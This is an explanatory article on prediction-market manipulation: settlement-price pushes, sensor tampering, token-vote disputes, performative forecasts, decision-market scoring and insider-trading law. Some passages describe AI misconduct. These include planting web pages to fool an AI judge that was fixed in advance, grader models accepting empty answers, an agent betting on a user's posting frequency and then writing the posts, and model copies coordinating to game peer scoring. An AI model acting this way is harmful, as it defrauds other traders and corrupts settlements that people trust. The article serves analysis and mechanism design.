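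Polymarket's fifteen-minute contracts point the same way. They settled by the same rule, but the trading imbalance before they closed rose by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on the price and no reversal. Dai and colleagues explain this with a model in which a push matters only if earlier buying and selling has left the price close to its starting point. If a share π of orders comes from informed traders, the chance that buys and sells balance exactly after an even number n of orders is

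C(n, n/2) × ((1 − π²)/4)^(n/2),

where C(n, n/2) counts the ways to arrange equal numbers of each. With π = 0.2, the chance is 48% after two orders, 20% after ten and 4% after fifty. A longer contract gives the price more time to wander away from the line. A large enough order can still drag it back, but the occasions on which a modest one suffices become rare.

### Who gained, and how much?

The researchers used Polymarket's public ledger to add up each wallet's profits. They called a wallet a manipulator if it had traded in at least five of the contracts with large bursts and made at least $2,000 on them overall. Only 821 of 243,155 wallets qualified. The amounts below are before exchange fees.

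| | Contracts with a large final burst | All other contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 821 suspected manipulators | +$8.2 million | +$0.1 million |
| Market makers | −$0.6 million | +$3.1 million |
| Everyone else | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

The $8.2 million is better read as the winnings of a suspicious group of wallets than as the proceeds of proven manipulation. Dai and colleagues read the top row as a sign that these traders had an edge only where there was manipulation, but they chose the wallets for having made money on those same contracts. Among 243,155 wallets, some would pass that test by luck, and lucky traders would also have no edge on other contracts. Choosing the wallets from half of the contracts and measuring their profits in the other half would separate luck from skill.

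Press reports have also given a much smaller figure, $1.28 million. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) describes it as the net transfer out of retail positions and puts the manipulators' gross gains at $8.2 million. An article with the same title from SMU, where one of the researchers works, also says that about $1.28 million moved from ordinary participants to more sophisticated ones.

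CryptoNexa's explanation doesn't fit the study's November version, in which the $8.2 million is already net of the group's losing bets and ordinary traders' net loss on the same contracts is $7.6 million. The smaller figure may come from an earlier version, first posted on June 30, or from a narrower calculation, so it isn't a reliable figure for the total that ordinary traders lost.

People can also bet on a prediction market's own price. Before the 2024 election, Polymarket ran a side market on which candidate would be ahead in its main presidential market on a particular Friday. Protos' *Did a Polymarket trader rig election odds for a side bet?* describes an apparent attempt to put Kamala Harris briefly in front. It failed, and the largest trader's profile showed a loss of over $52,000. A manipulator could have won by keeping the false price in place only until the side market closed,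 so the quick recoveries that Rhode and Strumpf found on busy exchanges would have come too late to prevent it.

### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport

In Paris, someone seems to have physically tampered with a temperature sensor. Polymarket reportedly settled its daily bets on the city's temperature using this one sensor, which the national weather service, Météo-France, ran near the edge of Charles de Gaulle airport. On April 6, 2026, the reading rose 4°C in twelve minutes and crossed 22°C, while other sources showed different figures. According to Euronews (2026), one trader had bet heavily on more than 21°C when the consensus was 18°C, and made almost €30,000.

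The sensor's reading jumped again on April 15. It reached 22°C, four degrees more than the day before, and a Polymarket user won $20,000 by betting on that number, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Euronews dates the jump to April 19, but several other outlets give April 15. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) found in Polymarket's data that, on the day of each jump, traders bet more than twice the usual amount for that month's Paris contracts.

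Infoclimat, an association of weather enthusiasts, flagged the jumps to Météo-France. The agency examined the station and the data, then filed a complaint with the airport police, alleging that somebody had tampered with an automated data-processing system. In a statement to DL News, it cited "physical findings regarding one of our instruments", which are stronger evidence than an odd reading alone. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the trader deleted their account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause.

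There is fairly good evidence that somebody interfered with the sensor, but the public evidence that the winning bettors did it is only circumstantial. When these reports appeared in late April, nobody had confirmed how it was done, and the police investigation was still open. The battery-powered hairdryer in most accounts began as speculation on internet forums, as did a rival theory about a cigarette lighter.

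If it was a hairdryer, the equipment cost almost nothing, and the winnings were $20,000. At those figures, even a $100,000 penalty deters a purely selfish trader only if the chance of getting caught is above about 20%. The weak point was the reliance on one unguarded instrument, because raising its reading by four degrees costs far less than warming the whole of Paris by that much.

### Statements, maps and reporters

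Some outcomes cost nothing to change, because one person controls them completely. In October 2025, traders had bet about $84,000 on which words Coinbase executives would use on an earnings call. At the end of the call, Brian Armstrong, the crypto exchange's chief executive, said he had been following the market and recited the remaining words: Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3. He seems to have meant it as a joke, and nothing suggests he had a bet on it. But a trader who had bet on a word and could persuade an executive to say it would have met the condition for profitable tampering at almost no cost. Kalshi has since suspended such "mention markets" in sports, after a reported investigation by the American derivatives regulator, according to Inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026).

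The next month, somebody changed only the official record. Polymarket had a contract on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, and settled it from a map published by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. Shortly before the contract settled, the map showed a Russian advance at the relevant crossroads, which later disappeared from the map. The institute acknowledged that somebody had made an unauthorised edit. It didn't say the motive was to win a bet, though the timing made many people suspect it.

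Bettors who can't edit the record themselves may pressure the people who write it. In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had struck open ground near Beit Shemesh. He later wrote that Polymarket bettors had pressed him to say instead that only debris from an interception had landed there, and that some had threatened to kill him. He didn't change the report. Pressuring him took the bettors only a few messages, and they didn't factor in the harm to him.

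People can also invent a record. Alethea's *Manufactured Odds* (2026) describes false stories tied to open markets, including fabricated quotations from named company officers. According to the report, networks of AI-written content can spread these stories faster than a company can correct them. Alethea sells services against disinformation, so it benefits if the threat looks serious. A fabricated quotation may move the price for a while, but it becomes outcome manipulation only if whoever settles the market believes it.

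### When the judges can bet

Polymarket settles its hardest disputes by a vote among holders of the UMA token, who get one vote for each token they have staked. A voter can also hold the disputed contract. For such a voter, the earlier condition still applies, except that c is now the price of enough influence to change the ruling.

In March 2025, Polymarket had a market, with about $7 million of volume, on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. It settled as Yes although the two countries had signed nothing. One large holder had cast about 5 million tokens through three accounts, roughly a quarter of the vote. Polymarket said that the ruling went against its users' expectations, but it gave no refunds. A quarter of the vote can't settle a market alone, so many other voters must have taken the same side, either because they believed it was right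 or because they expected it to win.

UMA takes a small part of the stake of anyone who votes against the final answer, so voters have a reason to want to be on the winning side. Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016) warn about rewards of this kind in *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*. If voters earn money by agreeing with the majority, each has to guess what the others will say instead of reporting what they saw. A large holder whose vote is predictable can then lead others to vote the same way without bribing anyone.

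Many disputes are about wording, which is a separate problem. In 2025 traders put more than $200 million into a market on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July. In June he appeared in a matching black jacket and trousers. Several news organisations called it a suit, but the token holders ruled that it wasn't. Everyone could see the photographs, so better evidence would not have settled the matter. In *Polymarket Faces Manipulation Allegations Over Bitcoin Betting Dispute*, Miller (2026) reports a similar dispute over whether MicroStrategy had sold bitcoin by May 31. A trader known as willo2 said he had lost $500,000 because Polymarket changed the rules. That is only his account, and losing traders often feel that the rules have changed.

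Freeman and colleagues designed a voting system for judges who may have bet on the outcome. Each contract pays a fraction of $1 equal to the share of judges who report Yes, instead of all or nothing, so with m judges, one vote changes its value by at most $1/m. The market pays the judges from a trading fee. Each judge's payment depends on whether their report matches that of another judge chosen at random, and the amounts are set so that a judge without a bet does best by reporting honestly.

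The probability that a colleague saw a Yes is μ1 if the judge also saw a Yes and μ0 if the judge saw a No, and c is halfway between μ0 and μ1. Two matching Yes reports earn each judge k(1 − c), two matching No reports earn each judge kc, and a mismatch earns nothing. A judge who saw a Yes expects k(1 − c)μ1 from reporting it and kc(1 − μ1) from lying. Honest reporting therefore earns k(μ1 − c) more on average, which equals k(μ1 − μ0)/2. A judge who saw a No gains the same amount from honesty.

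A judge with n contracts gains at most n/m by lying, so honesty pays if

k(μ1 − μ0)/2 ≥ n/m.

Suppose there are ten judges with up to 1,000 contracts each, so that a lie is worth at most $100. On a clear question, such as who won a basketball final, μ1 might be 0.9 and μ0 might be 0.1. Then k must be at least $250, and ten honest judges cost about $1,125 in all. On a vague question, such as whether an outfit is a suit, μ1 might be 0.6 and μ0 might be 0.4. Then k must be at least $1,000 and the judges cost about $3,000, even if they are no more corrupt than usual.

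The guarantee requires a limit on how much any judge can bet. Freeman and colleagues think this is realistic if the market picks its judges after trading closes, because nobody can then buy contracts knowing that they will rule on them. UMA's voters, however, can buy contracts in a market heading for a dispute and then vote on the outcome. Honest reporting is also only one equilibrium, since judges who expect their colleagues to lie can profit by telling the same lie.

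### Would a language model be a better judge?

An AI model acting as judge has no tokens or bets of its own, and it can read the rules of thousands of small markets that no committee would bother with. The political economist Andrew Hall has proposed choosing the model and prompt when a market opens and recording both on a blockchain. Traders would know in advance which model would decide, and nobody could replace it after seeing which way the ruling was likely to go.

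This removes the voter's conflict of interest, but the evidence can still be manipulated. If the judge searches the web, a manipulator can plant a page for it to find, and c becomes the cost of making that page convincing. Fixing the model in advance even helps the manipulator prepare, because the model, unlike a human judge, can be tested beforehand. Anyone can run it with the same prompt on a draft of the false page, revise the page until the ruling changes, and only then buy contracts.

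Language models that grade answers are sometimes easy to fool. In 2025 Zhao, Liu and colleagues found that models checking answers against a reference solution often accepted a response that was only a colon or an empty opening such as "Thought process:". Training on such examples greatly reduced the problem, but only for the kinds of tricks the researchers had anticipated. The AI stock traders in Wang and Saxena's study were also misled by false news, but a judge could take a day to look for confirmation, which those traders could not do.

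Neither experiment involved a real settlement with money at stake, so they can't show how often an AI judge would rule wrongly on Polymarket. An AI judge needs to be compared with token voters on the same disputes, using evidence that somebody has a reason to falsify. A panel of several models would be harder to deceive, but by less than its size suggests, because different models often make the same mistake. The simplest safeguard is to let the model propose an outcome and allow people to challenge it, but this brings back the human judges in the cases where the most money is in dispute.

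### What could software reach?

A program can't physically interfere with an event or its official record, but it could pay someone to do so. Many bets settle on things that a program can change directly. The table sorts these things by what an AI trader would need to change them.

| What settles the bet | What a program would need | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Online rankings and counters | Many accounts that play, download or vote | The platform's fraud detection |
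| Someone's posts | Access to that person's account | Ownership of the account |
| Web pages and maps | Permission to edit, or a break-in | Access controls and later corrections |
| Asset prices | An exchange account and enough money | The cost of trading; averaged settlement prices |
| Votes on disputed rulings | Tokens, or persuasive false evidence | The price of tokens; other voters |
| Weather readings | A person on the spot, or access to the data system | Physical security; comparison with other sensors |
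| National elections and earthquakes | Nothing within ordinary reach | The size of the event |

Rankings are probably the easiest target. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* points out that a trader with no connection to a song, a streamer or an AI model can profit by inflating its figures. The platform publishing the ranking may not know that anybody is betting on it. Castle sells bot protection, but the reasoning is sound. Music services, for instance, designed their defences against people who wanted royalties or fame, but a bettor can profit from inflating a song's figures without getting either.

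Influencing a market on how often someone posts requires access to their account, which an AI assistant may already have. If a person lets the same AI agent run their social media account and trade for them, the agent can buy contracts on how often that person will post this week and then write the posts. No security system would flag this, because the agent has permission to do both.

There appears to be no documented case of an AI trader altering an event or its record to win a bet without a person telling it to. In each case above, the known or suspected culprits are people, or nobody has identified a culprit. The bitcoin pushes are the most likely to have involved software, since they came in the last ten seconds of contracts that ran around the clock, most often at night and on weekends. But Polymarket's ledger doesn't show who or what chose a trade, so an unprompted case could have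 gone unnoticed.

The bitcoin scheme is also the one an AI trader could most easily discover by accident, because it requires no lie, no break-in and no understanding that the trade is manipulation. A program trained on profit, with access to both Polymarket and Binance, would only have to try buying bitcoin just before the close while holding contracts that pay out if its price rises. Whenever this made money, training would make the program more likely to repeat it.

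## What if the forecast itself changes the event?

A forecast alone can change some events, without any action outside the market such as warming a thermometer. If a newspaper reports an 80% chance that a bank will suffer a run, readers may withdraw their money and cause one. A forecast is self-affecting if publishing it changes the probability of the event. Computer scientists call this performative prediction.

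### A forecast that causes a bank run

Suppose that publishing a probability p of a bank run changes the true probability to 0.1 + 0.8p. A forecast of 20% makes the run 26% likely, and a forecast of 80% makes it 74% likely. Only a forecast of 50% is self-consistent, meaning it is still correct after people have read it.

Now suppose the forecaster is the only trader in a market that uses the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), with b = 100 and a starting price of 50 cents.

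| Published probability | True probability of a run | Forecaster's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 13.0% | $23.31 |
| 20% | 26% | $10.96 |
| 50% | 50% | $0 |
| 80% | 74% | $10.96 |
| 96.3% | 87.0% | $23.31 |
| 99% | 89.2% | $18.68 |

The honest forecast earns nothing, while publishing a 96.3% chance of a run earns $23.31. That forecast is wrong by about nine percentage points, and publishing it makes the run much more likely than the honest forecast would, without any tampering. Publishing 3.7% would earn exactly as much and would probably save the bank, so the payment gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the better outcome.

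The derivative of the expected profit shows where the incentive comes from. Write f for the true probability after publication and s for its slope, which is how much f rises for each unit increase in p (0.8 here). Per unit of b, the derivative is

(f − p) / (p(1 − p)) + s ln(p / (1 − p)).

The first term pulls the report towards the truth. The second pushes it away from 50%, because a forecaster can score better on a nearly certain event than on a toss-up. When a forecast is self-consistent, the first term is zero, so the forecaster gains by moving away from it unless s is zero or the forecast is exactly 50%. The self-consistent forecast in the bank example is exactly 50%, but the table shows that profit rises as the forecast moves away from it in either direction.

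### How large can the error be?

The bank run is an example of a general problem. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, honesty is normally the only best report, but *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that every such rule fails for some events that the forecast itself affects. The paper also shows that if the link between forecast and event is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the highest-scoring report is almost never self-consistent, leaving aside reports that give some outcome zero probability.

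The size of the error depends on the slope. Under the quadratic (Brier) rule, if the best-paid report is strictly between 0 and 1, it satisfies

p − f = s(p − ½),

so the error can't exceed half the slope. Suppose the slope is 0.2 and the self-consistent forecast is 70%. The forecaster does best by reporting about 77%, which makes the true probability about 71%. At a slope of 0.5 the error can reach 25 points. At steeper slopes the largest possible error shrinks, because the event follows the forecast more closely and no report can exceed 100%. In the bank example, the quadratic rule makes 0% and 100% the best reports, each wrong by 10 points, and the honest 50% the worst report of all.

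For yes/no events, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that make the error as small as the sponsor likes, but these rules penalize mistakes of the same size very unevenly. With their exponential rule and a slope of 0.8, keeping the error below 5 points requires penalizing a small mistake near 67% about 14 times as heavily as the same mistake near 50%. Keeping it below 1 point raises that ratio to about 600,000. They proved that every rule with such a guarantee has this kind of imbalance, and that no rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes. In their simulations with five outcomes and the quadratic rule, the average distance between the best-paid report and the true probabilities was 0.10.

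Even a perfectly honest forecaster may have a choice of forecasts. In another bank run they describe, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. A forecaster paid by the usual rules prefers 10% or 90% to 60%, but is indifferent between 10%, which is harmless, and 90%, which is ruinous.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proposes a simple class of scoring rules that, in a model with audits, removes the incentive to manipulate the event. The result covers only some of the ways a yes/no forecast can affect the event.

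### When does a forecaster exploit its influence?

A forecaster that takes the event's probability as given has no such incentive. Suppose it publishes 90%, sees that the chance of a run is now 82%, and publishes that instead. If it keeps updating this way, the chance falls to 75.6%, then to about 70%, and the forecasts approach 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several common training methods behave like this, because they adjust the forecast while holding the outcomes fixed.

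Training on past questions avoids this problem, since a forecast made today can't change last year's election. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways it could still arise. A model might search through possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score, or learn to maximise its score on past questions and keep doing so on live ones. Developers could also unintentionally select for models that influence events, by keeping whichever model scores best on live events.

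A market offers some protection against misreporting if each trader has only a small share of the money. Oesterheld and colleagues analyse a simplified market in which the published price is an average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by their money. Under the quadratic rule, a trader with 1% of the money misreports by at most 0.4 points when the slope is 0.8. A trader who dominates a thin market has nearly the same incentive to misreport as a lone forecaster.

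The order of trading also matters, because the incentive to mislead depositors falls on whoever expects to trade last. Suppose depositors react only to the closing price of the LMSR market, and a trader has pushed the price to 96.3 cents. A second trader can push it down to about 2 cents, which cuts the chance of a run to 11%. The second trader then expects to make about $245, and the first to lose about $224.

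### Forecasting the result of each action

For some events, no forecast stays accurate once people act on it. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the example of a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid outbreak is above 50%. If distancing always prevents the outbreak and the outbreak always happens without it, then a forecast above 50% leads to no outbreak and a forecast of 50% or less leads to one, so every forecast is wrong.

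A forecaster can avoid this problem by predicting what happens under each policy, such as few cases with distancing and many without it. Both predictions stay true whatever the government decides. This works if the forecast affects the event only through the decision, and nothing else influences both the decision and the event.

In a decision market, prices affect the events they forecast. Hanson proposed in 1999 that a company run one market for each possible action, take the action with the best forecast, and cancel the trades in the other markets. But then a trader's forecasts help determine which of its bets count.

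*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the problem with a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind two fifths. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only one third. If it says so, the company chooses wind and cancels the solar bets, so the trader earns nothing for its information. If it also claims, falsely, that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the trader is paid for correcting the solar price. The company then has a one-third chance of profit instead of the two fifths it would have had with wind.

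Othman and Sandholm identified the underlying problem in 2010. They proved that if a decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that a single expert will be honest about that action. In their example, plan A succeeds half the time and plan B a quarter of the time. An expert paid 100 times the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome expects −$69.31 if it is honest and the company picks A. If it lowers its forecast for A to 20%, the company picks B and the expert expects −$56.23. The expert gains by lying because plan B, though worse for the company, is easier to predict. In the solar case, by contrast, the trader lies because honesty would cancel the market in which it can profit by correcting the price.

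### Why the decision has to be partly random

Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can guarantee honest forecasts about every action only if each action has some chance of being taken. Otherwise a trader risks nothing by giving a false forecast about an action that will never be taken. The market must also divide each payment by the probability with which the company chose the action it took.

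The table applies this to the power company. The stakes are set so that correcting the solar price is worth $200 on average whenever that bet counts.

| Company's rule | Trader's expected profit from honesty | Trader's expected profit from lying about wind |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the action with the better forecast | $0 | $200 |
| Take it 95% of the time, with ordinary payments | $10 | $176 |
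| Take it 95% of the time, with payments divided by the action's probability | $200 | −$88 |

In the bottom row, the company chooses solar only 5% of the time if the trader is honest, but the trader's payment is 20 times as large when it does, so the correction is still worth $200 on average. The lie about wind now costs $288 on average, whichever action it makes more likely.

The random choice lowers this company's chance of profit only slightly, from 40% to 39.7%. But if the rejected action were using a dangerous drug or building a bridge likely to collapse, even a 5% chance of taking it would be unacceptable. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) calls the requirement to choose randomly a hurdle for decisions about loans and construction projects.

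Making the bad action rarer makes the payments more extreme. At ordinary stakes, the trader wins or loses $600 on the solar correction. If the company chooses solar 5% of the time, this becomes $12,000, and at 0.1% it becomes $600,000. A cautious trader may refuse such a bet even though its average profit is still $200. The sponsor also has to be able to pay, and Wang (2020), in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, describes insurance that would move the sponsor's risk to a third party. Finally, the company must follow through when the draw selects an action that everyone now believes is worse, because the incentive disappears if traders expect it to back out.

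The company could avoid randomness by asking one expert to recommend an action and paying it according to how good the outcome is. Chen and colleagues show that this works for a broad class of preferences. The method suits a company that wants profit, but Hudson points out that the decision maker must put a value on every outcome, which is often difficult. By relying on one expert, the company also loses the market's ability to combine many people's information.

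### Scoring forecasters against one another

Hudson proposes a way to get honest advice without random decisions. Two or more forecasters predict the result of each action, and each is paid its own score minus the average score of the others:

payment to i = s(i) − [sum of s(j) over the other forecasters] / (n − 1),

where s is a strictly proper score for the action taken and n is the number of forecasters. Steering the company towards a predictable action no longer pays, because it raises everyone's score equally.

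The company choosing between plans A and B could use the more favourable of two forecasts for each plan. If one forecaster lowers its forecast for plan A to 20% while its rival honestly says 50%, the company still picks A. The liar scores $22.31 less than its rival and has to pay the difference. If both say 20%, the company picks B and they tie, but either could then gain $22.31 by switching to the honest 50%. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the company takes its preferred action and receives honest forecasts about it. Among rules that treat actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only this type of scoring can achieve that.

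His theorem covers forecasts about actions, but the same scoring also helps in the bank example. Suppose depositors see the average of two forecasts, and one forecaster says 50% while the other exaggerates and says 90%. The chance of a run becomes 66%, and the forecaster who exaggerated loses about $16 on average instead of making a profit.

The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities and treats the others' reports as fixed. Two copies of one AI model given the same prompt may violate the second assumption. If they always answer alike, each scores exactly zero whatever it reports, so lying doesn't lower its score. A model that recognised this could coordinate with its copy without communicating. The scores always sum to zero, so the copies still couldn't gain from them and would need another reason to lie, such as an outside stake in the decision. The proof doesn't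 rule out such coordination, but researchers haven't observed it in a deployed system.

Hudson's experiments offer some reassurance about training. He trained small neural networks to forecast the results of eight possible actions for a simulated decision maker, and deliberately let training reward them for influencing the choice. Networks scored alone became less accurate across the full set of actions, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. Networks scored against a copy of themselves kept improving, even when the copy gave identical forecasts. Training held the copy's answer fixed during each adjustment, so the network was never rewarded for moving both answers together. But a language model might be able to reason about its copy, which these networks couldn't do.

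Models from different companies would be less likely to give identical answers, though they still share many errors. Forecasters in a market usually have different information, but Hudson leaves that case to future theoretical work. In *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), Brown and McCormick still describe using markets to make real decisions as a hard problem.

### Do market prices really change events?

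A forecast can change the event only if people act on it. *Price as Focal Point* argues that they do under some conditions, because people can infer from a public price what others are likely to believe. A donor who privately doubts a candidate may keep giving until a falling price suggests that other donors are about to stop.

*Price as Focal Point* uses Joe Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 presidential race as its main political example. Polymarket's odds that he would withdraw rose from about 19% before his debate with Donald Trump on June 27 to roughly 50% the next day. But donors and party leaders had watched the same debate, so we can't tell from the timing whether the price influenced them. The paper doesn't claim that the market caused the panic, and it describes the size of any effect as unknown.

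It calls finance the strongest case. After a high inflation figure in April 2024, the estimated chance of a June rate cut fell from roughly 50% to 19.4% in a day on FedWatch, a tool that infers the chance of interest-rate changes from market prices. Traders and firms use these figures to plan, so the figures could plausibly affect other prices. The episode shows that the probability responded to the news, but it isn't evidence that the probability influenced the Federal Reserve.

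Forecasts could also defeat themselves if the favourite's supporters stay at home. Remain lost the Brexit referendum after betting markets gave it about a 75% chance on the day, but a favourite with a 75% chance loses one time in four even without this effect. *Price as Focal Point* cites a 2014 study by Rothschild and Malhotra, which found that the effects of public forecasts on behaviour are mixed and often overstated.

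It also proposes an index of which price moves will influence people, based on whether the move lasts, whether traders agree, and how many of them contributed to it. After the June debate, the price of a Trump victory jumped 11 cents but was only 2 cents above its old level four hours later. After the attempt on Trump's life in July, a jump of similar size held for the same four hours. The index therefore predicts a stronger response to the July move. This is speculative, because nobody has tested the index against what donors or journalists did next, and some of its inputs are rough judgements.

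There is better evidence that a market's existence can change an event. Coinbase's Brian Armstrong, for example, recited the words that traders had bet on. But he was reacting to the list of words, and there is no sign that a different price would have changed what he said.

To test this properly, researchers would have to push prices at random, as Rasooly and Rozzi did on Manifold, and then compare how often the events happened. Few people make important decisions based on Manifold's prices, so the effect would probably be too small to detect. Pushing the price of a bank-run contract on a widely watched exchange might measurably change the chance of a run, but it would be indefensible.

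Without such a test, nobody knows the slope for a real market, and the 0.8 in the bank example is only an illustration. If the slope were 0.02, a trader who controlled the price and was paid under the quadratic rule would exaggerate an 80% forecast by only about 0.6 percentage points. The slope is probably largest for bank runs and currency crises, where people act on what they expect others to do. It could also be larger for an AI model that gives the same forecast to millions of users than for a single trader, but both of these claims are speculation.

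## What do laws and exchange rules say about inside information, manipulation and AI traders?

If a soldier knows about a secret raid and buys contracts that pay if it happens, the soldier is betting on a sincere belief and moving the price towards the truth, but is also using a secret that belongs to someone else. American law forbids some bets of this kind and permits others, while much of Europe treats prediction markets as gambling. Legislators wrote most of the relevant law before AI models could trade.

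### The dispute over inside information

The best argument for letting insiders trade is that a prediction market exists to collect information, and insiders have the most. Internal markets like those at Google and Microsoft depend on employees betting on what they know about their own projects. Commodity markets also allow a good deal of trading on private information. A grain company can trade wheat futures on what its own buyers have learned about the harvest, which makes the futures price more accurate.

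One objection is that insiders drive other traders away. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, a share μ of orders comes from insiders who know the outcome, and everyone else buys or sells at random. In a model that the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published in 1985, a market maker breaks even only by charging

(1 + μ)/2 dollars for a Yes contract, and paying (1 − μ)/2 dollars for one.

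If 2% of orders come from insiders, the ask and bid prices are 51 and 49 cents. If 20% do, the prices are 60 and 40 cents, and an honest trader whose research suggests a 55% chance can no longer trade profitably. The market gains the insiders' knowledge but loses this trader's. PTG (2026), commenting on a proposed federal rule, says market quality requires fair access to relevant information.

Bets can also give away secrets. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes a search by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit research group, for Polymarket wallets that had bet at least $2,500 on outcomes priced at 35% or less. The group picked out 566 wallets, which typically placed one lucrative bet from a new account and then cashed out. Of these, 152 had bet on military markets, with an average win rate of 97.2% and total winnings of $8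 million. The win rate may partly reflect how the group chose the wallets, because a wallet that lost its bet would have had nothing to cash out.

There is more direct evidence that other traders notice such bets. Hours before the United States began bombing Iran, one of these wallets bet on American military action, and two others copied it with bets of $200,000 and $100,000. A foreign intelligence agency could have watched the same public ledger. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that transparent trading helps expose insiders (Stephanie, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*, 2026). That may be true, but it can also expose the secret before anyone catches the insider.

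### Cases from 2026

The best-documented case concerns Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an American Special Forces master sergeant. Prosecutors say he helped plan the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information* alleges that he opened a Polymarket account on December 26, staked about $33,034 on roughly 13 bets and made $409,881. He then allegedly asked Polymarket to delete the account, falsely claiming he had lost access to his email.

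Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, and jury selection began in Manhattan on December 7. Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026), citing CNN, describes the case as the first criminal prosecution for insider trading on prediction markets. His lawyers say he could have relied on public information, and he never broke his nondisclosure agreements because he never disclosed anything. The judge has ruled that they can't present his compliance with those agreements as a defence to insider trading.

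If the allegations are true, his bets did little to make the market more accurate. Someone who turns $33,034 into about $443,000 has paid at most 7.5 cents on average for each winning contract, so the price was still far too low while he was buying. An insider who wants to keep buying cheaply has an incentive to move the price as little as possible.

The bets on the strikes against Iran are similar. Mondaq's *Prediction Markets Under the Microscope* describes one account that made over $493,000 from a $61,000 stake and another that made more than $553,000. The second account placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news became public, when the market price implied a 17% chance. A more accurate price in that last hour might have been very useful to the people about to be bombed, but it would have been of little use to most others.

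These are individual cases, and no study appears to have compared the accuracy of similar markets with and without insiders. Supporters of insider trading could also reply that insiders would affect prices more if their trading were legal, because the threat of prosecution keeps them few and cautious.

Other cases involve more ordinary jobs. A teleprompter operator employed by the federal government appears to have made about $90,000 on Kalshi by betting on the president's speeches. Law360's *Kalshi Says Gov't Employee Traded On Trump Speeches* reports that the exchange was working with the federal regulator on the case. Tupikova's *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (2026) covers a KPMG employee who reportedly faced charges in September over bets on companies that the firm audits. People now give AI assistants documents such as speeches and audit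 files.

### What American commodities law forbids

The main federal rule is Rule 180.1 of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rule forbids intentional or reckless fraud in connection with futures, commodity sales and swaps, a broad class of financial contracts. Knowing more than other traders isn't fraud. A trader generally breaks the law only by deceptively obtaining or using confidential information in breach of a duty to its source.

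A fan who happens to see a star player limping can bet against the team, but the team's doctor probably can't. A bot that copies a suspicious wallet's trades from Polymarket's public ledger is in much the same position as the fan. It profits from an insider's knowledge, but neither the bot nor its owner has broken a promise to anyone.

Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Commodity Exchange Act, the main commodities law, has also barred federal employees from trading for personal gain on nonpublic information they acquired through their jobs. Van Dyke faces charges under this law and for wire fraud.

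Price manipulation is a separate offence. Under the traditional test, the government must prove that the trader was able to influence the price, that the price was artificial, and that the trader caused the artificial price and specifically intended to cause it. To prove an attempt, the government needs to show only the intent and some step towards carrying it out. Tampering with an event can also break the fraud rule if it involves deception, so a bettor who secretly interfered with a thermometer would probably break it.

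In March 2026, the CFTC's enforcement director named insider trading on prediction markets as one of his five priorities (Greenberg Traurig, *Prediction Markets: A CFTC Enforcement Update*). The Securities and Exchange Commission is also watching these markets, particularly contracts on corporate earnings, according to Stephanie's *SEC eyes enforcement action over prediction market insider trading* (2026).

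### Swap or bet?

The CFTC's powers over these markets depend heavily on whether an event contract counts as a swap. Van Dyke's lawyers say his trades were bets rather than swaps. Prosecutors reply that American military action and Maduro's removal have economic consequences, which is part of the legal definition of a swap. The judge left the question for trial, and the answer could decide three of the five charges.

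Exchanges, like prosecutors, need the contracts to count as swaps, but they need this so they can argue that federal law overrides state gambling laws. If the contracts are bets, states can demand licences or ban them. By June 2026 the CFTC had claimed exclusive authority in litigation across more than a dozen states, and DeFi Rate's *CFTC Prediction Markets Rule Defines Gaming* notes that the agency had won preliminary injunctions in the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware.

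In New York, by contrast, judges have ruled against the exchanges. On July 7 a federal judge refused to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi, as PYMNTS reports in *Judge Rejects Kalshi Argument That CFTC Supersedes State Gambling Rules* (2026). In November a judge in Manhattan also ruled against Novig, a sports exchange, holding that its contracts are not swaps (Tupikova's *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules* (2026)).

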